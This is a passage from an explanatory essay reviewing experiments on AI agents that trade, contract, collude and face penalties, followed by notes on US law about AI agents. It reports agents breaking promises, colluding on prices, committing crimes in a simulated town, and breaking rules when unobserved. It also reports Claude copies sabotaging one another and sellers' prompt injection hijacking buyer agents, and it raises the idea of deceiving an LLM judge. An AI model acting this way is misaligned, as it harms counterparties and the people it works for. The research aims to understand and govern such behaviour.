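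The token budget is a more promising case because the users are few and the software already counts tokens. Each researcher could own a share and sell part of it to someone with more urgent work. An agent that wanted another user's tokens would then have to buy them rather than interfere with that user. Paliskara and colleagues did not test this, but they found that adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value let teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator. This suggests that those teams mostly lacked a good way to set priorities. A market might provide one, but agents that never act or that place an order before reading their messages need better design instead.

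More property rights would not lower high prices, because the sellers already own their goods and may charge what they like. They use that freedom when they collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that competition law generally requires an agreement. It is not clear that two agents have made one when they settle on a high price by watching each other. Regulators would need rules about the software or the prices themselves, perhaps with penalties like those researchers have begun to test on AI agents.

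Deceptive sales pitches are a different problem because US law already forbids them. But hardly anyone will sue over the material of a watch case, so enforcement requires an agency that tests selling agents and fines the firms that run them. The copying machines would also need inspectors, since buyers can only pay less for problems they can see. No private owner can stop one state from undercutting another's rules, so that requires a national law or an agreement between states.

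Even the fishery, where property rights did the most good, needed a regulator to set the catch limit. Catch shares worked in Alaska because an authority could count the fish at the dock and punish boats that took too many. Markets for AI agents would need similar authorities, and people would have to keep enough political influence to make those authorities act.

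## Contracts and trade between AI agents in experiments

In an experiment, such an authority can be a few lines of code that carry out every contract. Researchers have used this setup to test whether AI agents do better when they can make binding contracts, and which agents get the gains.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a board game called CT-Bench for *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two agents, Red and Blue, start in the same corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, an agent must use up a chip of the same color. Seven squares are red, seven are blue, and the start and the goal are green. Red has 14 red chips, Blue has 14 blue ones, and each also has two green ones. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left. An agent that fails to reach it scores nothing. The shortest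 route takes six moves, so an agent that completes it using only its own chips has ten left and scores 70.

In the main version of the game, one agent promises to pay for some of the other's moves instead of swapping chips, usually in return for a similar promise. It decides whether to keep its promise when the move comes up. By then it may already have received the help it needed, so the other agent faces the same problem as the seller in the sale without a court. Each agent is instructed to be selfish and care only about its own score.

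The 80 boards are of three types. On 20 independent boards, each agent can reach the goal with its own chips. On 20 mutually dependent boards, each agent needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, which are asymmetric, Red can reach the goal alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

Before the first move, the agents can spend up to eight turns negotiating a contract. Wyse and colleagues tried three forms:

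- A code contract lists squares and says who will pay for each. Software transfers the chip when the agent moves there, and an agent that has run out of the chips it owes scores zero.
- A natural-language contract is simply the negotiation itself. A judge model, Qwen-3-235B, rereads it at every move and decides whether it covers that move.
- A points contract transfers no chips. Each agent promises the other up to 20 of its own final points if it reaches the goal, which gives the other a reason to help.

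Six models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models) were tested, and each played against copies of itself. The table shows averages over all the boards.

| | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Both agents finish | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Code contract | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Natural-language contract | 75% | 57% | 33% |
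| Points contract | 78% | 62% | 30% |

Code contracts helped, but they did not make the agents much more honest. The agents made 38 percent fewer promises and broke nearly as large a share of them as before. The benefit went mainly to models that had been doing badly. Qwen-3-30B broke 94 percent of its promises without a contract, and a code contract raised its joint score from 52 to 82 percent. Haiku 4.5 broke 1 percent, and its joint score rose from 91 to 93 percent. Llama Scout was an exception, since it broke about half its promises and gained nothing from code contracts.

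The contracts also mattered much less when no agent had to deliver first. In a second version of the game, where agents could swap chips on the spot, code contracts raised the joint score only from 81 to 84 percent. This fits the theory of the sale, in which the court is useful because it makes it safe to deliver before the other side pays.

On mutually dependent boards, both agents reached the goal in 46 percent of games with a natural-language contract, compared with 61 percent without a contract and 79 percent with a code contract. The judge's mistakes don't explain the poor result for natural-language contracts, since it made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves. Each agent needed help with two squares, but contracts of both kinds covered only about 1.3 squares per agent. Agents with code contracts made up the difference with further promises, proposing 3.0 such arrangements a game.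 Agents with natural-language contracts proposed only 1.4, and when they declined to trade, they nearly always cited the contract as the reason. Evidently, an incomplete contract can leave agents worse off than no contract if they believe it is complete.

### When one side does not need the other

Asymmetric boards are the harder test because Red needs a reason to help. Suppose both agents have a six-move route and Blue is one red chip short. Alone, Red scores 70 and Blue scores nothing. If Red spends a red chip on one of Blue's moves, Red drops to 65 and Blue gets 75. Blue can promise Red 10 points in return, which leaves Red with 75 and Blue with 65, both more than they would score alone.

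On asymmetric boards without contracts, none of the models' games left both agents better off than playing alone. With contracts, only 6 to 10 percent of games did, depending on the form of contract. Code contracts raised Blue's average score by 68 percent but made no significant difference to Red's. In about half of these contracts, each agent agreed to pay for the same number of squares, although only Blue needed the help.

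That is good for Blue and for the total. But trade that benefits only the weaker side depends on the stronger side not noticing, and the owner of a Red agent would have little reason to keep signing such contracts.

Red bargained harder over points. In 39 percent of the points contracts on asymmetric boards, only one agent stood to receive anything. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red asked for 20 points in exchange for a single red chip, Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18. Blue would still have kept more than 50 points, so even this lopsided bargain was worth signing. GPT-4.1 agreed to a points contract in every game but never finished an asymmetric board with both agents ahead, probably because the contract specified how to share the points but not which agent would supply the chips for each square.

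Better information favored the stronger party. On asymmetric boards, Red secured a net 12.9 points when GPT-4.1 agents could see each other's chips and routes during the negotiation, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't.

A more capable agent does not always score higher, though. Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with the much weaker Qwen-3-30B on mutually dependent boards. When Qwen moved first without a contract, it averaged 52 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3. GPT-4.1 had kept 34 of its 43 promises, while Qwen had kept 6 of 102. A code contract raised the averages to 65 for Qwen and 49 for GPT-4.1. Enforcement therefore helped GPT-4.1 more, the agent that had been keeping most of its promises.

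Most of these figures come from a single run per board, and the models tested are much less capable than current ones. Newer models seem to need contracts at least as much.

### Contracts compared with reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7 when they played once with no mechanism to support cooperation. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated with any regularity.

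Repeated play with the same partner raised the average to 59. A mediator, which plays for any agents that delegate their choice to it, raised it to 70, and contracts raised it to 80. To make a contract, each agent proposed payments that depended on what the players did, the agents voted, and software enforced the winning proposal. Like damages in the earlier sale, such payments can make defecting unprofitable.

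Reputation worked surprisingly badly. Agents that changed partners every round but could see each new partner's record averaged only 32, and only 23 when they could also see the records of that partner's past partners. They cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record yet. A public record of AI agents' conduct would do little good if other agents, unlike the Maghribi merchants, don't know how to use it.

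The results also bear on Hendrycks's worry that competition selects for selfish agents. Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection by increasing the population share of models that scored well. With no mechanism, the average fell from 7 to 2 as the more cooperative agents died out. With contracts, it rose from 80 to nearly 100. Institutions can therefore make selection favor cooperation, at least where every breach is visible and every payment goes through. The games did not include undetected cheating, which is Hendrycks's hardest case.

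Gains were uneven here too. Under contracts, GPT-4o averaged 45 points and the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114, which is more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Contracts can transfer points between players, and Gemini received some of those transfers. GPT-4o negotiated poorly but still did much better with contracts than without any mechanism, when it averaged −13.

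### The same traders under different rules

Even when contracts are secure, buyers and sellers still need a way to find each other and agree on a price. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) varied only how they do this. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could supply it at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each agent could trade once per period. The best possible outcome was three trades, creating 120 units of value in total. Chupilkin ran this market with four model families under five sets of rules, for 200 periods each.

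| Market form | How a trade happens | Share of possible gains | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submits a sealed bid or ask, and software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive one at a time and accept an offer, post one or pass | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Posted offers | Sellers name prices and each buyer picks one | 66.5% | 1.52 |
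| Posted bids | Buyers name prices and each seller picks one | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | Software pairs buyers with sellers at random, and each side makes one proposal | 56.4% | 1.91 |

Bilateral bargaining most resembles two agents privately negotiating a contract, and it lost the largest share of the possible gains from trade. Random pairing caused some of this loss. If every agent had offered exactly its value or its cost, random pairs would have realized about 84 percent of the possible gains on average. Agents lost another 28 percentage points by holding out for a better price when each could make only one proposal.

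The rules also affected who profited. Buyers took 84 percent of the gains when sellers named the prices and only 14 percent when buyers named them. The agents that went first apparently made such generous offers that they gave away most of the value. In CT-Bench, the agent that went first did better. Red, which always opened the negotiation, secured about 60 percent of the points in the contracts even on boards where neither side was stronger. These results don't establish whether making the first offer generally helps or hurts an AI agent.

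An agent that does well under one set of market rules may do poorly under another. Gemini 2.5 Flash realized all the possible gains from trade in the call market but 35 percent in the continuous double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 realized 64 percent in the call market and 81 percent in the auction. Testing agents in only one of these markets could lead someone to choose the worse agent for the other.

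Chupilkin's agents could not cheat, because software completed every sale. The software also lowered any bid above the buyer's value and raised any ask below the seller's cost. The experiment therefore shows how much can go wrong even when property and contracts are secure, though only in a market with one fixed set of values and costs.

### Agents that trade for people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees. In December 2025, a Claude model interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and the company gave each of them $100 to spend. For a week, the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on an office messaging system without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

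Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which the deals were not carried out. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. Participants made about two more deals when they had Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

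Weaker agents do not seem to have reduced the number of deals. The three other versions of the market averaged about 199 deals each, slightly more than the real one. The agents' model mostly affected who got the better price.

People with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, but the sample is too small to show whether there was a real preference. Participants were also judging hypothetical deals, since only the all-Opus market was real. People who had lost money might look harder, but they would have no second market for comparison, and a seller who got $38 could not tell from the price that another agent would have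 got $65.

The outcome of a negotiation may depend more on the agent holding the money than on the agent asking for it. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), one agent held $100 with instructions to keep it, and another agent asked for some of it. Over 1,049 games among 15 agents, the holder's identity explained 47 percent of the variation in how much changed hands, and the asker's explained 2 percent. With the most extreme agents removed, the figures were 22 and 4 percent. These were requests for gifts, so one agent's gain was always the other's loss.

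Sadab and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 conversations in which one speaker persuades another, as a firm might do to build a sales agent. After training, the model gave away 84 percent of its money, up from 12 percent, apparently because the conversations contained hardly any refusals. A firm that trains an agent to sell should probably not also let it manage the budget.

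### Sellers that lie

Project Deal was a market among colleagues, and Anthropic did not try to make it adversarial. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a less friendly market simulated at Microsoft. Up to 100 customer agents search for restaurants or building contractors among 300 businesses, question the businesses' agents, and place orders. All the customers and businesses are fictional.

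When the customer agents received the three best matches for each request, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse with more options. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* announcement reports that raising the limit on search results from 3 to 100 cut the total benefit to customers from about 1,800 to 600 when Claude Sonnet 4 acted for the customers.

In another test, businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some invented awards or reviews, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the agent reading it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost entirely unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it used prompt injection. The two small models were also swayed by invented awards and reviews to buy from the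 manipulative business.

Honest businesses could also gain an unfair advantage by answering first. Every model that managed to shop chose the first proposal it received in 60 to 100 percent of cases. Bansal and colleagues put this advantage at ten- to thirtyfold. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from responding faster than from improving its food.

The marketplace handled every payment centrally, so a business that made a sale always got its money. But customers could not get a refund, leave a review or complain about a false award. Because the marketplace enforced payment but not honesty, it protected the income of dishonest businesses as well as honest ones. The experiment provides little evidence about how these sellers would fare under ordinary consumer law, but it shows why a market of AI agents would need something like it.

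### An enforcer that no agent could attack

CT-Bench enforced its code contracts automatically, catching every breach at no charge to the agents. An agent that could not deliver lost its whole score, so being unable to pay damages did not protect it. No agent could hide its chips, delay enforcement or tamper with the software. The experiments therefore test whether agents can write and use contracts, but provide little evidence about agents that would rather defeat the enforcer. The stakes were also points or household goods, which gave agents little reason to attack the enforcement system.

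Some of that protection could carry over to real transactions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts (2026)* describes a system that checks each of an agent's actions against a signed contract before allowing it, and can withhold payment until the agent proves it has done the work. A malicious agent cannot break the terms from inside this system, but both sides must trust a third party to run it. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found that a central host protected agents from one another only while the host was honest. Their agents also had no way to attack the underlying protocol.

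A more obvious weakness of natural-language contracts is that a party may be able to manipulate the judge. The judge in CT-Bench was a language model that read everything the two parties had written. In Microsoft's simulation, restaurants took over other language models with a few lines of text. A party that stood to lose a large sum could try to hide similar instructions to the judge in its negotiation messages. Wyse and colleagues measured how often their judge misread an agreement, but not how it would respond to a party trying to deceive it.

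## Rules and penalties among AI agents in experiments

A contract binds only the agents that sign it. Rules against theft, price-fixing or interfering with a rival's work also have to hold for agents that never agreed to them, and societies mostly back such rules with penalties. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker set out when a penalty should work. He treated a crime as a choice like any other, which people make if they expect to gain from it. A penalty therefore deters someone who cares only about the average result if

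probability of paying the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the crime.

In the sale example, cheating gained 2 and the court took away 3 each time it acted, so the court met this condition when it acted on more than two thirds of breaches.

Suppose an agent gains 80 points by intimidating another agent and loses 210 if a court convicts it. The agent loses points on average if more than 38 percent of cases end in conviction, since 80 / 210 is about 0.38. If victims report one case in three and every report leads to a conviction, the average penalty is 70 points, so the agent still gains 10 on average. If only half the reports lead to a conviction, the average penalty is 35. The authorities could then deter intimidation by raising the penalty above 480 points, but only for agents that have that many points to lose.

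This arithmetic applies to an AI agent only if the agent wants what the penalty takes away, knows about the penalty when it acts, and changes its behavior when the crime is no longer worthwhile. An agent that starts each task with an empty memory may well not know about the penalty, and an agent that is playing a character may not change its behavior. An owner who pays the fines can make up for some of these failings, because the owner has a reason to replace an expensive agent or rewrite its instructions even if the agent never understood the fine.

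### Fines for dividing a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared an enforced ban on collusion with a written one, which would be much simpler to impose. In the simulated market, two firms each decided how much to make of the same two products, and prices fell as total output rose. Firms in such a market can collude without communicating if each specializes in one product and leaves the other to its rival. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. Each model competed sometimes against a copy of itself and sometimes against another model.

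One version of the market had no rules. In another, the agents' instructions prohibited collusion and market division and warned that someone might be monitoring them. In a third, enforced version, software checked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. Penalties started with a warning, rose to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 percent of a round's profit, and could include suspension from the market. A firm could earn relief from penalties once the market had looked competitive for two rounds in a row.

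Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based this on Becker's condition. For example, if collusion raised a round's profit from 100 to 130, a fine of 35 percent of that profit would be about 46. Fining at least two thirds of the colluding rounds would then outweigh the extra profit from collusion. If the fine were 100 percent, fining one colluding round in four would be enough.

The table shows the results of 90 runs under each set of rules. The score ranges from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

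| Rules | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference on average, and it may have backfired with two copies of GPT-5 Mini, whose score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings of models and narrowed the range across pairings from 2.40–3.60 under the written ban to 1.53–2.07. The narrower range would help a regulator who can't tell which model runs each firm.

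The threat of a fine alone was not enough to deter collusion. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, many more than one would expect if the agents had worked out in advance that collusion was no longer profitable. One GPT-5 Mini firm had paid over $3,000 in fines by round 25 and still had not had a clean round.

The comparison is also somewhat biased toward enforcement. Agents in the enforced market received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to comply, such as making more of both products. These notices might have achieved part of the effect without fines. The software also fined firms for the same patterns that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to measure collusion, so a firm could have learned to avoid those patterns while still keeping output low. Total profit fell by 16 percent, partly because of the fines, so it is hard to tell how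 much customers would have gained.

### A town with one habitual offender

Hyland-Wood and colleagues deliberately chose agents likely to misbehave. They rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town where ten agents run by a Grok model had all died within four days. In the new version, ten copies of Grok 4.20 with different personalities could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. Violence raised an agent's influence, which raised its pay.

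The researchers compared four arrangements, with five runs of three simulated days each. In two of them, a proven report led to an immediate penalty. One of these relied on witnesses, and the chance of proving a report was set to match police figures from New South Wales, which range from 6.5 percent for arson to 48.6 percent for intimidation. The other used a signed record of every action, which proved any true report.

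| Enforcement | Crimes | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 3 | 0 |
| Penalties, proof from witnesses | 267 | 43 | 17 |
| Penalties, proof from a signed record | 260 | 11 | 11 |
| Software refuses every crime | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The towns with penalties had more crime than the towns without, but the difference probably means little, because single runs with penalties ranged from 2 crimes to 123. Victims also had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did. When a follow-up experiment let agents report from anywhere, they reported about a third of all crimes. The signed record proved 92 percent of those reports, while witnesses proved 42 percent. Total crime was also lower with the record, at 118 crimes compared with 154.

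One agent, called Anchor, committed 86 percent of the crimes in the follow-up and received 54 of the 57 penalties. After paying a penalty, an agent typically committed its next crime one simulated hour later. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that penalties did not deter Anchor, whose profile includes the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict." But a rational agent might have done the same, because the expected penalty was smaller than the gain. Most of the crimes were intimidation, which had the gain of 80 and the penalty of 210 used in the example above. Anchor was penalized for 23 percent of its 233 crimes, so its expected penalty for each act of intimidation was about 49.

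An earlier experiment by Hyland-Wood and colleagues provides better evidence that payoffs mattered little in this town. They compared six pairs of runs, each with one run with the benefits of influence and one without. Crime was lower without the benefits in three pairs and higher in the other three.

The remaining nine agents may have been easier to deter. They committed 11 crimes when the signed record supplied the proof and 28 when witnesses did. However, one version's instructions said that a reported crime was always proven, while the other's said only that it might be, so the agents could have been responding to that wording rather than to anything that happened in the town. Reporting also carried a risk, since offenders committed 32 crimes across the two versions against agents that had reported them.

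Software that blocks crimes before they happen avoids these problems, because it works even if the agents don't care about the rules. But it can block only the actions its designers have listed. In one run that allowed a limited number of intimidations, the agents used up the allowance and then started punching. Such software also cannot detect whether a permitted message is a lie.

Refusal also gives whoever runs the software a great deal of power. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues let one organization host the town and cheat, its agents committed 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints about them and all 55 false charges that it brought against other organizations' agents. The victims kept filing complaints, but none proposed removing the cheating organization's agents. A system in which every organization checked every action prevented both the crimes and the false convictions.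 Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed that system themselves, which is a reason for some caution, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data.

### Who chooses to live under penalties

Earlier experiments often relied on agents to restrain themselves. In GovSim (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had agents share a resource, such as a fishery, with no outside authority. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that the resource collapsed in 43 of 45 combinations of model and scenario.

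Agents could in principle supply the missing authority themselves, but they would have to give up something of their own to punish others. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether agents would do this, using a game that economists had designed for people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put some or all of them into a common pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the seven agents, so each token contributed returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor. An agent that free-rides, keeping all 20 tokens, is therefore about 15 tokens better off than if it had contributed them, whatever the others do.

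Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups. In one, members could spend a token to reduce another member's tokens by three or increase them by one. Members of that group can deter a free-rider with few tokens. If the other six each spend one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18, more than the 15 it gained. But each of the six would still prefer that the others do the punishing.

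| Model | Chose the punishing group | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% |
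| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed less than the others, and three of the five chose the group without punishment more than half the time. In one explanation of its choice, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing was best where nobody could enforce cooperation. But o3-mini at medium effort always joined the group with punishment. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each. Much more capable models have since replaced all of these.

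The models that cooperated hardly used punishment. People who played the original game punished each other 1.66 times for every reward, while GPT-4o's ratio rounded to zero. The possibility of punishment may have kept GPT-4o agents contributing, or they may have been inclined to contribute anyway, in which case a determined free-rider could have exploited them. The high-effort version of o3-mini, which punished the most relative to rewards, earned 37 tokens a round, fewer than the 40 that agents would get if nobody contributed or punished.

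Reasoning models may respond well to penalties that someone else imposes, even if they don't readily cooperate voluntarily. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, the newer models mostly defected when nothing supported cooperation, but they cooperated reliably once contracts made it worthwhile.

### Corrupt and expensive courts

Even a large penalty deters little if victims can't afford to sue or the judge sides with the offender. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a company and its three workers in an isolated town. The company tried to make money by, for example, cutting wages or spending less on safety, and the workers could negotiate, sue, strike or damage property. DeepSeek's chat model played all four parties as well as the judge and the legislature. Each version of the simulation covered four months and ran six times.

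The workers' welfare score, which combined their cash, pay, hours and safety, averaged 59 without law and 68 when a legal system developed from scratch. At first the workers did slightly better without law, because strikes and sabotage won them concessions. The company then offered some of them bonuses to stop. It tried tactics like this eight times, and in seven of them fewer than two workers kept protesting. Even with law, whenever the legislature closed a loophole, the company looked for another way to save money at the workers' expense.

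In the corrupt version, any ruling or new law that favored the workers had a 70 percent chance of being reversed. The workers filed about half as many lawsuits, 3.7 per run instead of 7, while the company went from 0.8 to 4.3 and now sued more often than the workers did. In another comparison, workers had to pay a fee and miss work to sue, and their welfare averaged 70 instead of 75. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, so it could easily be due to chance.

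The deterrence condition explains why such obstacles should matter. If a company that withholds 100 in wages only has to pay back the 100 when it loses in court, withholding wages is profitable unless every worker sues and wins. If the court also reverses 70 percent of the workers' victories, deterring the company would require making it pay more than 333 for each loss that stands, even if every worker sued and initially won.

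### Out of the officer's sight

No authority can watch everything, so a legal system also depends on what agents do when nobody is enforcing the rules. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small town in which agents fleeing a fire come to a red light. In some runs, traffic officers told them to wait. GPT-4o agents broke the rule in 5 percent of their decisions when within three squares of an officer and in 65 percent when more than twelve squares away. At an exit without an officer, they broke it about as often as agents in a town with no officers. The next day, with the fire out, agents on their way to work broke the rule 4 to 9 percent of the time, about the same as in the town without officers.

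The officers' influence seemed to end when they left, but this is weak evidence, because without a fire the agents had hardly any reason to cross on red and a lasting influence would not have shown. A better test would start a second fire after the officers had gone. The officers also never punished anyone. The effect of their distance was partly built in, because the agents were instructed to worry less about detection the farther away an officer was.

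A simpler type of agent, without those instructions, provides cleaner evidence. When someone else crossed on red first, these agents followed 58 percent of the time on a day without an officer and 42 percent on a day when an officer stood by and said nothing. The officer's presence seems to have reduced how often they followed, but only by about a quarter.

### When nobody is in charge

Agents can also do harm because nobody has decided whose instructions take priority. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model, initially unaware of one another, had four hours to each convert the same program into a different programming language. According to a summary by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, some conflicts escalated to sabotage, and how they ended depended strongly on the generation of Claude. In one case,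 the agents organized a performance contest and the losers stood down. This small institution worked without any penalty, but the winner had chosen performance measures that favored its own work.

Agents that share a goal can still neglect a rule if each treats it as someone else's job. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance lives against money.

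Teams of one manager and eight programmers usually built software that caught fewer cases than the software a single agent built with the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A model's result on one task did not reliably predict its result on another. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, 3 points.

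Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points across the models. When the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements, the gain was 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable. A group chat raised the share by 13 points on average, but the results varied too much to rule out chance. Neither reviews by colleagues nor telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety reliably helped.

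In the agents' logs, programmers in ordinary teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished software or to fix a danger when they found one. These differences account for most of the gap on the sepsis task, though Srinivasan and colleagues found a weaker link on the news task. No agent faced a penalty in either task. A safety lead makes it more likely that someone notices a problem, and that was often enough because the programmers had nothing to gain from hiding it. Competing firms often do gain from hiding problems, so an inspector without the power to fine them would probably achieve less.

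### Payoffs or words

Agents might obey a rule because a penalty makes breaking it unprofitable, or because they imitate the fear of punishment they learned from human writing. The difference matters because an imitator may ignore a penalty that has no familiar human counterpart, or stop responding to penalties when its instructions give it a more reckless character.

Wang and colleagues found strong evidence of imitation in another part of their study. They gave 10,000 simulated people profiles based on national statistics and put each in a single tempting situation, such as a chance to shoplift from a luxury store. Crime rose sharply when the researchers told the model, Qwen2.5-72B, that people rarely got into trouble for it, and fell to zero when they told it that serious consequences were likely. The crimes and punishments existed only as descriptions, so the agents had nothing to gain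 or lose from them.

Without any mention of punishment, 1.2 percent of Qwen's characters stole, close to the real theft rate of 1.35 percent in the country being simulated. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the real one counts recorded thefts per head of population, while the simulated one is the share of people who stole when they had the chance. The results also varied by model. When Llama-3.3-70B imitated the same population, about 12 percent of its characters committed assault, compared with 0.25 percent of Qwen's.

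The market experiment suggests that the agents followed their payoffs rather than imitating law-abiding managers. Both the ban and the fines reached the agents as text, and imitators should have responded to the ban. Only the fines changed their behavior much, although the text about fines also came with more advice. The reasoning models that free-rode also seem to have followed their payoffs. But they often justified their choices with game theory, so they may have been repeating a textbook answer to a familiar problem. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the rules of the game, o1-mini largely kept defecting and Llama-3.3-70B largely kept cooperating, which looks more like fixed habit than calculation.

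A cleaner test would keep the wording the same and change only the size of the fine. If half of all crimes lead to conviction and each crime gains the agent 80, an agent that responds to payoffs should offend when the fine is 150 and stop when it is 170. An imitator would probably treat the two fines alike.

Small simulations also make rule-breaking unusually easy to detect, because software could watch every move of two firms or ten townspeople. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a society needs a large population with lasting relationships, rules, and members with their own goals, and that existing simulations have only some of these features. In a large market, an authority would first have to discover that something was wrong and then find out which agent did it, so the probability of a penalty could be much lower.

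The law can avoid part of the problem by penalizing the people and companies that deploy agents. They respond to money whether or not their agents do, and they can change an agent's instructions or switch it off. In the town with the dishonest host, the organization decided to cheat, so a fine on one of its agents would not have penalized the party responsible.

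## What a court needs before it can hold an AI agent to account

As of late 2026, a court can act against an AI agent only through the people and companies behind it. No AI system is yet a legal person, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. AI systems are legally property, and *Against Coercion* (2026), which argues for changing that status, observes that their owners are the companies that developed them. An agent therefore doesn't own the money it spends and isn't a party to the contracts it negotiates. According to Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), the legal scholar Adrian McCullagh considers the technical label "AI agent" legally inaccurate, because software without legal personality cannot assent, hold property or bear responsibility.

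The contracts that software makes still bind people. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent." Under the act, two such programs can form a contract between the people or firms using them, even if no individual knew of it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects these contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A shopping agent can commit a household to a purchase much as a vending machine commits its owner to a sale.

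Companies have had little success in avoiding liability for their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a boy's suicide in which Character.AI argued that product liability law did not apply because its chatbot was a service. A federal judge in Florida did not accept that argument in May 2025.

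California has barred one such defense. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause, so the statute does not make owners liable for everything their agents do.

At least four US states prohibit AI personhood, according to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026). Utah's 2024 law, for example, bars government bodies from recognizing legal personhood in AI, along with plants, animals and bodies of water. By contrast, a draft bill in Delaware would let AI agents run companies in a temporary trial. Delaware's secretary of state told *Government Technology* that an agent probably could not even start a limited liability company under the current rules.

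Whether a court pursues the owner or the agent, it has to work out who acted and find assets to take. The threat of losing those assets also has to matter to whoever could have prevented the harm.

### Which agent did it

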